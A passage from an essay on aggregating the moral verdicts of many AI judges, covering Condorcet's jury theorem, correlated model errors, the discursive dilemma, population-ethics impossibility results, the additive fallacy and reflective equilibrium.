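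Independent judges with the same error rates should have reached about 94% accuracy by voting. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Kohli also tried giving better judges more weight, but this closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when the weighting methods could use the correct answers.

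All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or one in eleven. If the theorem's premises held, there would be almost no such unanimous errors.

These tasks don't involve ethics, and Kohli's standard of correctness would not suit moral questions. If a moral verdict were right whenever most people agreed with it, a majority that approved of slavery would have been right.

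Law is somewhat closer to moral judgment. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model chose the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

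Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who knows which model to trust. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average, so anyone choosing a model blindly would have done better to use the vote. People are nearly in this position in ethics, because they have no answer key to identify the best judge.

### Asking one model again or asking another

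An operator can fill a panel with different models or with repeated samples from one model, which vary because the model picks its words partly at random. Li and Hai (2026) compared the two kinds of panel in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions.

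Li and Hai picture each verdict as coming from a hidden score, one part of which all the judges share while the other part is each judge's own. The latent correlation ρ is the shared part's portion of the variance. When many judges vote, their own parts cancel out and the shared part stays. If one judge is right with probability p, the majority of an infinitely large panel still errs with probability

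Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

For repeated samples from one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00, so the extra samples typically added nothing. For models from different families, it was about 0.6. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 means an infinite panel would still be wrong 14% of the time. The correlation of 0.6 agrees well with Kohli's result, because it corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.4 for judges as accurate as Kohli's models.

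In the competition mathematics that Dinardi and colleagues studied, the most common of five answers from one model was right more often than a single answer. This is compatible with the finding about repeated samples, because a model can slip in a different place each time it does a long calculation, and such slips rarely lead to the same wrong number. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are more likely to match, and a model with a mistaken opinion will probably express it every time. Moral deliberation involves both slips and mistaken opinions. Resampling might correct an argument that left out a relevant fact halfway through, but it would hardly ever correct a model's view of the moral status of shrimps.

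Panels work better when their models differ, but choosing the most accurate models can backfire. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives an example from a medical test. A panel of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% gets a question about nerve cells wrong because nearly all of them make the same error, while a mixed panel from several companies, with an average accuracy of 72%, gets it right. Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the most accurate models would always be best if errors were independent, and that some error remains however many models vote when errors are equally and positively correlated across all pairs of models, even if the votes are combined in the best possible way.

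Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to get varied judgments. In the Colombian test, the strongest models resembled one another more than they resembled weaker models from the same company. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the models people would most want on a moral panel are also the most likely to agree with one another.

### What a split vote tells people

Even a panel that satisfies Condorcet's premises will often look divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often at least two advisers end up on each side. For K independent advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance is

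1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, but a user sees a split with at least two advisers on each side about 61% of the time. If each adviser is less than 80% accurate, such a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once there are enough advisers. This first happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with six at 60%.

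On the theorem's premises, the probability that the majority is right depends on the size of its lead, so disagreement among AI judges doesn't mean the panel has failed. If 14 judges with 70% accuracy split eight to six, the majority is right with probability 0.845, the same as if only two judges had voted and agreed.

Suppose 1,000 AI judges split 510 to 490 on a moral question. If they are independent and each 60% accurate, a 20-vote lead means the majority is right with a probability above 99.9%. But such judges would usually split about 600 to 400, and almost never as closely as 510 to 490. A reader should therefore doubt that the judges are independent and 60% accurate before trusting the majority.

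Too little disagreement is also a warning that judges may not be independent. If nine independent judges each had a 68% chance of being right on every question, all nine would be right on about 3% of questions. Kohli's nine models averaged about 68% accuracy, and all nine were right on 29% of questions. This is partly because some questions are easy for every model, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for a lack of disagreement that remains after adjusting for question difficulty, and treat it as evidence that the advisers depend on one another.

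### Whether there is a correct answer to vote on

The theorem assumes that one option is correct, and moral realists think many moral questions have a correct answer. An anti-realist could instead define the correct option as the one a particular person would endorse after reflecting well. A judge's competence is then the probability of predicting that option. If equally good ways of reflecting would lead the person to different conclusions, the panel has nothing to converge on. A large vote would still produce a winner, and the vote count would not show that there was no single answer.

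*MOREBENCH* (2025) is a test of moral reasoning that allows for the possibility that a dilemma may have several defensible answers. Moral philosophers and other experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Most of the criteria concern what the reasoner should notice and how it should weigh considerations. To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, and the difference was not significant.

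That result shows that a panel could score very well on reasoning and still split evenly on what to do. Adding judges to break the tie would mostly measure which conclusion the models are more likely to reach. The result doesn't show that both conclusions are correct, since the designers wanted criteria that were neutral between them.

### Whether AI judges do better than a coin

Nobody can measure p on contested moral questions, because measuring it requires knowing the right answers. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* that many tests of AI morality instead record whether models agree with common human attitudes. Agreement shows that a model has learned prevailing opinion, including any errors in it.

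The nearest evidence comes from other subjects in which people judge arguments without an experiment or proof to settle them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals. They kept 92 pairs on which a researcher had a strong preference after discussing the proposals with a colleague. They estimate that other researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nearly all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

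With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is hard to tell which models judge better. Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. One calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and added that Fable had written very little reasoning and could not search the web.

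Whether voting would improve on Fable's 60% depends on why Fable makes errors. If the errors are random lapses, with a 60% chance of success on every pair, Condorcet's theorem applies and the majority verdict of 101 runs would be right about 98% of the time. But the majority would still score 60% if Fable has settled opinions that are right on 60% of the pairs. Li and Hai's results on repeated samples make this second possibility much more plausible, though an operator could easily test it on these proposals by running the model 101 times.

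Models did better in a broader set of tests. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined three benchmarks on a scale where random guessing scores 0. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6. The researchers put the practical ceiling at about 91 because the experts' own ratings are noisy. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

In the largest part of this index, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. The scores measure how strongly a model's ratings correlate with those of human experts, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes them. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could gain points by repeating Cooper's oversights and lose points by avoiding them. Agreement between raters was high when others rated the same arguments, which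 is some reassurance about the ratings.

Another part of the index tests whether separate instances of one model give consistent answers. If one instance puts the probability of claim A at 30% and another puts the probability that A and B are both true at 40%, they can't both be right. Averaging the answers of many instances would remove such a conflict if it were random, but not if the model reliably rates the more detailed claim as more likely, as people often do.

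AI judgment is much stronger on tasks where results provide feedback. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments for a fixed problem in AI research. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the best human attempts, reaching the experts' scores with less than half the compute. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

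AI judges are probably much better than a coin flip on ordinary moral questions, such as whether to read a friend's diary, and none of this shows that they are worse on moral questions in general. But the theorem requires competence on the questions people want settled, and a good average can hide a group of questions on which every judge is misled. *MOREBENCH* provides some evidence of a shared leaning, since the models it tested favored Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce, and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty. It suggests that common training methods may be responsible, so a panel of such models could agree because of how companies train them.

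### Whoever writes the options

How an operator describes a question can decide the outcome of a vote. Suppose 1,000 AI judges consider whether a government may take organs for transplant from people who refused while alive. On a yes-or-no ballot, 400 vote yes and 600 vote no. A second ballot offers three policies: compulsion (taking organs even from people who refused), taking them from everyone who hasn't opted out, and taking them only from people who opted in. The 400 judges who voted yes choose compulsion, but the other 600 split 310 to 290 between the alternatives, so compulsion wins.

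The judges hold the same views on both ballots. If opting out is the right policy, they satisfy Condorcet's condition on the first ballot, because 60% of them correctly reject compulsion. On the second they fail List and Goodin's condition, because they choose compulsion more often than opting out. Adding judges would make the panel more certain to get the first ballot right and the second wrong. A judge's competence therefore depends on the list of options, so an operator can't measure it on one list and assume it holds for others.

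The best answer may also be missing from the ballot. One kind of everyday dilemma in *MOREBENCH* is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show she cares. A sensible guest might eat half and thank her warmly, but a ballot that offers only eating or refusing excludes that answer. Adding "neither" may not be enough, because AI judges may not choose it. Of the five Colombian law questions that no model answered correctly, the correct answer was "both" for one and "none" for another. Manrique and colleagues observe that models tend to choose a concrete, plausible option instead.

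Splitting a complicated question into several votes on its premises changes the options again, and can produce verdicts that contradict one another.

### The dispute over epistemic democracy

Political philosophers have argued about these premises for decades, with human voters in mind. Epistemic democrats believe that democratic decisions deserve respect partly because they tend to be right, and Condorcet's theorem seems to give this view mathematical support.

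David Estlund, himself an epistemic democrat, rejected that support in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He saw no good reason to assume that voters do better than chance on the questions that divide them, since shared prejudices could make them do worse. The odds of being right by chance also depend on how a question is divided into options. Estlund defended democracy more modestly, as a procedure that does better than random and that people with different outlooks can all reasonably accept. He also argued that knowing better doesn't alone give anyone authority over others. On that view, an AI panel would have no right to settle humanity's values just because it is usually correct.

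Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann defend the theorem at length in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018). They accept that voters rely on shared evidence, and they weaken the premises accordingly. The reliability of a large electorate then approaches that of an ideal reader of the shared evidence, rather than certainty. If that evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, the electorate will be wrong about that often, but so will any expert who depends on the same evidence.

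This is a good defence of voting compared with rule by a few, and it partly carries over to AI. A large panel may read its common evidence better than one careless copy. But human voters also have evidence they don't share, because nurses, prisoners, farmers and refugees have seen different things. Copies of one model learned from the same text. If people wrote little about how a practice felt to those who suffered from it, every copy lacks that information.

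### The diversity theorem

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a large and inclusive group can outperform a small group of experts because its members see problems in different ways. She relies on a model that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004.

In Hong and Page's model, problem-solvers look for the highest point on a ring of 2,000 numbered positions with random heights. Each solver has a short list of step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 11. It moves when one of those steps leads somewhere higher and stops when none does. A team works in relay, with each member starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can move higher. In the simulations, ten randomly chosen solvers usually finished higher than the ten who did best alone, because the best ones had similar lists and got stuck in the same places.

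Hong and Page also proved a theorem that assumes all the solvers are fairly able, none of them always finds the best solution, and wherever one gets stuck, another in the pool can improve on its solution. Under these assumptions, if the pool is large enough, a sufficiently large random team will almost certainly beat a team of the same size made up of the best individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked this result in 2014 as a misuse of mathematics. She argued that the theorem follows trivially from its assumptions. A large random team contains every kind of solver it needs to find the best solution. The team of the best performers consists of copies of a single solver, because the pool is so large that it contains many of them, and they all get stuck in the same places. She also objected that the simulations showed the advantages of random search more than those of diversity.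 In her view, none of this supports conclusions about real groups of people.

Her objection to the clones is strong for human teams, since nobody staffs a committee with ten copies of the same expert. But using clones is normal practice in AI, where a company picks the model with the highest scores and runs thousands of copies. The theorem, whether or not it is trivial, correctly explains why the thousandth copy adds so little. This practice also undermines Landemore's step from numbers to diversity, because extra copies don't add perspectives the way extra citizens usually do.

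The assumption that causes more trouble in ethics is that the solvers on the ring all agree which of two positions is higher. This agreement lets a team keep every improvement that any member finds. But if one moral reasoner moves from "only humans matter" to "shrimps matter too", another may regard this as a step down. Diversity would still produce more arguments and counterexamples, but the team would have no agreed standard for choosing which to keep. In Landemore's account, people also deliberate before they vote, which can bring out better arguments but also make their errors more alike.

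### Using a panel's verdict

AI panels are useful for finding random error. An operator can ask one model the same moral question 50 times, and if the verdict changes from run to run, a single answer deserves little weight. Once the share of each verdict has stabilized, more runs estimate the model's tendencies more precisely but add no evidence about whether it is right. The money is better spent on models with different training. To find models whose errors differ, the operator could measure how correlated their errors are on moral questions that people regard as settled, though the models may make the same errors more often on unsettled ones.

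The voting rule can also depend on how bad a mistake would be. For an irreversible decision, such as which values settlers take to other stars, people might require a unanimous vote. If each of five independent judges would wrongly approve a bad plan 25% of the time, all five would approve it about once in a thousand times. As the latent correlation between the judges approaches one, that rate rises towards 25%. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence than a divided vote if judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Something like this could happen if an unsound moral argument persuades every model for the same reason.

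The greatest danger is that a shared bias can easily pass for consensus. If a shared prejudice gives every copy a 70% chance of choosing the wrong answer to a question, someone who consults one copy has a 30% chance of hearing the right answer, and may treat what they hear as one opinion among many. Someone who consults a million copies will see about 700,000 votes for the wrong answer, because voting removes the random error but not the bias. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent, so a warning about correlation may not be enough to stop people from being impressed by such a vote.

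The reasons given by the other 300,000 copies may be more valuable than the verdict. Many copies will have given the same few reasons in different words, so an operator could have another model group the reasons and show people one example of each. In the Colombian test, the right answer was almost always among the 15, but counting votes often discarded it.

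## Combining separate verdicts into one position

Majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when every judge is consistent. Suppose three AI judges consider whether it would be wrong to create a certain digital mind, a computer program that may have experiences. They agree that creating it would be wrong if and only if the mind can suffer and nothing else in its life would make up for the suffering.

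| | Can it suffer? | Would any suffering go uncompensated? | Is it wrong to create it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An operator who collected the majority answers would have a position that no judge holds. The first two answers, together with the rule all the judges accept, imply that creating the mind is wrong, but the third answer is that it isn't wrong.

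### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars drew attention to this problem in 1986, because a majority of judges can accept each condition for liability while a majority still rejects liability. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called it the discursive dilemma, since it can arise in any group that needs a common position on several connected questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*.

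List and Pettit (2002) give a workplace example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They think this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can all bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise has two supporters, but all three oppose the sacrifice. If the group follows the majority on each premise, it makes a sacrifice that every member opposes.

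List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. They looked for a rule that turns the judges' views into a group view. The group view must be complete, so that it accepts either each proposition or its negation. It must also be consistent and include every proposition under consideration that follows from the ones it accepts. They then set three conditions on the rule:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of judges' views, as long as each judge's own view is complete, consistent and includes what follows from it.
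- Anonymity: it makes no difference which judge holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the judges' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule can meet all of these requirements if the propositions include two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

In the digital mind's case, each premise has two supporters, "wrong" has one and "not wrong" has two. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts both premises and "not wrong", which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the group can't accept "not wrong", so it has to accept "wrong". It must then accept both premises, since they follow from "wrong", which contradicts the assumption that two supporters are not enough.

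Combined judgments can be inconsistent even when judges give numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. Averages fail in the same way. Dietrich and List prove a related impossibility theorem that covers many problems in which one quantity depends on two or more others.

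### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from the results, or by voting only on the conclusion. In the digital-mind case, the group would conclude that creation is wrong under the first method and permissible under the second.

To compare their accuracy, suppose three judges are each right about each premise 70% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. The table gives the chance that the group reaches the right conclusion.

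| Which premises are true | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Voting on the conclusion does slightly better when creating the mind is permissible, partly because judges can reach that answer for the wrong reason. If the mind can't suffer, for example, a judge might wrongly think it can but that its pleasures make up for the suffering. *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision* similarly reports that voting on premises is clearly better at reaching the truth for the right reasons, while voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable if any reasons will do. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) also favour voting on the premises. The reasons matter in ethics because people will use them to judge the next case, such as a digital mind whose pleasures are less intense.

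The difference grows with larger panels. With 10,001 judges, voting on the premises is almost certain to give the right answer in every row, but when both premises are true, voting on the conclusion is right only about 2% of the time. Each judge gets both premises right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so slightly more than half of the judges usually reject a true conclusion. Judges can therefore meet Condorcet's condition of being right more than half the time on every premise and still fail to meet it on the conclusion.

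Dietrich and List show that a large panel would almost never contradict itself if its judges were independent and competent on every question, including the conclusion, because the truth is consistent. If a panel of 10,001 AI judges contradicts itself, people should suspect that the judges are not competent on at least one question or that they share mistakes.

### Choosing the premises

Voting on the premises requires people to agree on which claims are premises, but List and Pettit note that "One individual's conclusion may be another's premise." In court, legal doctrine usually settles which claims are the premises. In ethics, someone might be more confident that creating the mind is permissible than that it can suffer, and use the first claim to judge the second.

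A group can also take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers constrain later ones. If the three judges vote on suffering, then compensation, they must conclude that creation is wrong, which is judge 1's position. If they vote on suffering, then wrongness, they must conclude that something compensates for the suffering, which is judge 2's position. If they vote on compensation, then wrongness, they must conclude that the mind cannot suffer, which is judge 3's position. The judges' views are the same each time, but the order changes the group's position on both ethics and the nature of the mind.

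Computer scientists have developed methods that don't need an order. One is to choose the consistent position that differs from the judges' answers in the fewest places, but finding it can take an enormous amount of computation when there are many questions. In the digital-mind case, the three judges' positions tie, because each differs from the other two judges' answers in a total of four places.

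The economists Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins objected that such counting treats one disagreement as two. A judge who changes her verdict on whether the mind can suffer may also have to change her verdict on creating it, so Duddy and Piggins would count this as a single change. On their measure, judge 1's position is a total of two changes away from the other judges' positions, while each of the other positions is a total of three changes away from the rest. Judge 1's position therefore wins, and the combined verdict is that creating the mind is wrong. This verdict depends on how distance is measured, which an operator could easily mistake for a technical detail.

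Groups could instead accept only claims with very broad support. If there are k propositions, not counting negations separately, and the group accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, its position is always consistent. Fewer than 1/k of the judges reject each accepted claim, so at least one judge accepts them all. Since that judge's views are consistent, the group's position is too. A claim needs more than two-thirds of the votes when there are three propositions, and more than 99% when there are 100, so a panel that had to answer many connected moral questions would usually leave most of them open.

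The dilemma arises only when judges disagree, so identical copies that always gave the same consistent answers wouldn't face it. A panel of varied judges is better at avoiding shared mistakes, but it is also more likely to disagree in the ways that cause the dilemma. Majority voting still gives a consistent result if the judges can be placed along a single line, for example from most to least worried about digital minds, with the supporters of each claim at one end and its opponents at the other. The result is then the view of the judge in the middle.

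### Steps that lead to the repugnant conclusion

Even judges who agree about everything can reach a contradiction, because principles that each seem compelling may be impossible to satisfy together. An example is Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, which leads to the repugnant conclusion by small steps.

Suppose 100 stands for an excellent life and 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Each round below adds people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else. It then makes everyone equally well off, at a level above the previous average.

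| Starting population | People added | Population after levelling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 10 at 40 | 20 people at 80 |
| 20 people at 80 | 20 at 30 | 40 people at 60 |
| 40 people at 60 | 40 at 20 | 80 people at 45 |
| 80 people at 45 | 80 at 10 | 160 people at 30 |
| 160 people at 30 | 160 at 5 | 320 people at 20 |
| 320 people at 20 | 320 at 2 | 640 people at 12 |

An operator could give each of the 12 steps to a different judge. The judges who consider an addition would probably say that it doesn't make things worse, since nobody loses and the new people have lives worth living. Those who consider a levelling would probably say that it makes things better. In the first round, ten people lose 20 points each and ten worse-off people gain 40 each, which raises the average from 70 to 80 and removes the inequality.

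If all 12 judges are right and "better than" is transitive, a population of 640 people at welfare 12 is better than one of ten people at welfare 100. Further rounds can bring welfare as close to zero as one likes. A thirteenth judge who compared only the first and last populations might well call the last one worse. The operator would then have 13 plausible verdicts that can't all be true, and no indication of which to reject.

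Looking at a step in isolation can also hide what matters about it. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy quotes Parfit's view that inequality produced by mere addition "does not make the outcome worse", even though Parfit calls it a bad feature. A judge who saw only ten people at 100 beside ten people at 40 might count the inequality against that population. To follow Parfit, she would have to know that the second group would otherwise not exist.

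### Arrhenius's five conditions

Because some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, Gustaf Arrhenius looked for a conflict among conditions that they would find harder to give up. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions, other things being equal:

- If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then the equal one is better.
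- A slight gain for one person is not better than giving some large enough number of others excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.
- If one person is slightly above a certain level and enough others are well below it, putting everyone at that level doesn't make things worse.
- For some number of people with bad lives, adding them is never better than adding people with good lives, however many good lives there are.
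- For any existing population, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

The fifth condition rules out what Arrhenius calls the very repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that a population with many people in agony can be better than one in which everyone has an excellent life, if it also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, implies this. A thousand people with a welfare level of 100 each have a total of 100,000. A thousand people at −100 and 300,000 people at 1 have a total of 200,000, so total utilitarianism ranks the second population higher.

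Separate judges would probably approve each condition, since most of the conditions require only that some suitable number exist. The conflict appears only when someone works out what the conditions imply together, and Arrhenius needs several intermediate results to do this. Comparing claims two at a time may not reveal such conflicts. In the digital-mind case, the three majority verdicts conflict even though any two of them are compatible.

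The theorem also assumes that a finite series of slight steps leads from any level of welfare to any other, which the five judges would have had no reason to consider. Some critics deny this, which leaves room for a ranking that meets all five conditions by giving excellent lives priority over any number of lives barely worth living. Arrhenius thinks lives differ finely enough for the assumption to be plausible. Someone who combines the verdicts therefore has to examine the assumptions that connect them as well as the verdicts themselves.

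### When one factor changes the weight of another

A panel might avoid general principles and score the factors in a particular case, such as how much harm an act does or whether it breaks a promise. A program could then add up the scores. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) argued against the assumption that moral factors combine by addition.

Philosophers often rely on this assumption when they compare two cases that differ in only one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an example by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under water and leaves him there. Rachels thought their behaviour was equally bad and inferred that killing is never in itself worse than letting die. Kagan objected that a factor can matter in some cases and make no difference in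 others.

Suppose a man is crossing a frozen lake towards a woman. She can break the ice in front of him or see that it is thin and say nothing. Either way, he drowns. A panel might score the wrongness of her conduct like this:

| | He is a harmless stranger | He is trying to kill her |
|---|---|---|
| She breaks the ice | 10 | 0 |
| She says nothing | 4 | 0 |

The judges who consider the stranger would conclude that killing someone is 6 points worse than letting them die. If a program added those 6 points to the score for letting the attacker drown, it would rate killing him in self-defence as seriously wrong. Yet most people think she is allowed to break the ice if she has no other way to survive.

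A defender of addition can reply that the table records only verdicts, not the weights behind them. Suppose self-defence subtracts 12 from an act's wrongness, and any act that scores zero or less is permissible. Breaking the ice under the attacker then scores −2 and saying nothing scores −8. Killing still adds 6 to the score, but both acts are permissible. This implies that the woman should prefer to say nothing if that would also save her, which seems reasonable. The example is therefore less damaging to addition than it first appears, though the panel could not have found these weights by scoring every permissible act as zero.

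Kagan also asked why factors should add rather than, for example, multiply. The difference is smaller than it seems, because taking logarithms turns multiplication of positive numbers into addition. This conversion fails if self-defence multiplies wrongness by zero, since zero has no logarithm.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that addition really requires separability, which doesn't depend on any particular choice of numbers. A factor is separable if changing it while the other factors stay fixed affects the ranking of options in the same direction, whatever those other factors are. Some factors seem to fail even this test. A nurse who enjoys treating a wounded prisoner seems better than one who does it without feeling, but a guard who enjoys torturing the prisoner seems worse than one who doesn't, so no single score for enjoyment fits both cases.

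Treating enjoyment of kindness and enjoyment of cruelty as different factors can restore separability, but a judge then has to know what a person is enjoying before she can decide which factor is present. *A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker, 2022) defends the idea of weighing reasons on a scale against the objection that their weight depends on context. If Tucker is right, addition may still be the correct final step, but someone has to look at the whole case to find the weights.

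Others doubt that any formula could do the weighing. Berker describes a tradition that includes W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. Philosophers in this tradition deny that a finite set of rules can settle every conflict between duties. If they are right, an operator needs a reasoner with good judgment for the last step, rather than a program that applies fixed weights.

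### Dividing the work of combining

Even when every subquestion has been answered correctly, someone still has to find conflicts among the answers, choose what to give up, and notice when one consideration changes the importance of another. Many reasoners can share much of this work, as long as each receives enough of the problem.

The search for conflicts between moral principles is easy to divide among many copies. Fifty principles contain about 2.1 million groups of five, so a million copies could examine about two groups each. A copy that received Arrhenius's conditions as one of its groups might find the contradiction, although the proof might still take a long line of reasoning. The number of groups also grows quickly as principles are added, reaching about 255 billion groups of five with 500 principles.

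Copies can also judge whole cases when the effect of one factor depends on others. If 30 factors are each present or absent, a panel that can score them separately has 30 questions to answer, but if their effects depend on one another without any simpler pattern, it has about a billion possible cases to judge. A million copies could judge about a thousand cases each, but every ten additional factors would multiply the work by about a thousand.

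To decide what to give up, an operator could ask each of 1,000 reasoners to work out a complete position, then choose the position closest to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the average-voter rule. It requires fewer than 500,000 comparisons between pairs of positions, which copies can make in parallel. If each reasoner's position is consistent, the chosen one is too. But the rule can't combine the best parts of two positions, and in the digital-mind case it produces the same three-way tie if it counts every differing answer.

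These methods save time by giving many reasoners different sets of claims, different cases or the same whole problem. Each reasoner still has to consider all the potentially conflicting claims together. That is easy for Arrhenius's conditions, which fit on a page, but much harder for a moral outlook with thousands of connected beliefs, because rejecting one belief to remove a conflict may create new conflicts.

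## Adjusting a whole body of moral beliefs

When people find a conflict among their moral beliefs, they often change one belief and then look for what else has to change. Philosophers call a careful version of this reflective equilibrium. According to Beisbart and Brun's *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the idea to explain how people can justify rules of logic. John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

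### How the procedure works

Suppose a woman is confident that boiling a dog alive is wrong and that boiling shrimps alive is fine. Rawls would first want her to check that she is well informed and calm, and that she has nothing to gain from either judgment. She then looks for a principle that would explain what she thinks, such as "causing an animal severe pain for a trivial benefit is wrong."

The principle explains her view about dogs, but if shrimps feel pain, it conflicts with her view about shrimps. She has to revise whichever she finds less convincing, so she might limit the principle to mammals or change her mind about shrimps. She then tests the revised set of beliefs on other cases and keeps adjusting it until her principles and judgments agree. She may revise any of them, even her firmest convictions, which Rawls called "provisional fixed points".

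In narrow reflective equilibrium, she would look only for principles that match her original judgments, and revise the few that don't fit. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred wide reflective equilibrium, which requires her to also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as theories about shrimp nervous systems. Her moral beliefs might change a great deal as a result. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle and every argument for it, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

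Daniels added that the outside theories must have some support of their own. If the woman believes that shrimps feel no pain only because she is sure that boiling them is fine, her belief about their pain can't help justify boiling them.

### The argument against splitting

Most philosophers read reflective equilibrium as a form of coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, coherentism is a minority view among philosophers who study knowledge in general but widely accepted in ethics. David Brink, who defends both coherentism and moral realism, starts from the familiar problem that if beliefs need support from other beliefs, the chain of support must go on forever, stop at beliefs that need no support, or include beliefs that support one another. Sayre-McCord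 (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, observed that moral philosophers rely on coherence without saying so whenever they refuse to accept conflicting principles or demand a unified system.

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) makes a related point about science, that experience tests beliefs together and not one at a time. For example, when astronomers found Uranus off its predicted course, they could have given up Newton's law of gravity, but they assumed instead that there was an unseen planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they looked for another planet, but this time the law was wrong. In both cases, astronomers could not tell from the observation alone which belief to change.

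These ideas suggest an argument against dividing moral deliberation among many reasoners. A moral belief's justification depends on how well it fits with all the others. A reasoner who works on one subquestion sees only some of those beliefs, so it can't tell whether its answer is justified. Elgin (2005), in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*, notes that people who ask what justifies each proposition separately almost inevitably picture justification as a line running from premises to conclusions. HCH is a tree in which answers travel only upwards. If moral beliefs support one another in all directions, a tree like this seems to be the wrong structure for justifying them.

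### Whether every belief depends on all the others

Foundationalists reject the argument's starting point, because they think some beliefs need no support from others. If "it is wrong to torture a child for fun" is such a belief, a copy that received only this claim could justifiably accept it.

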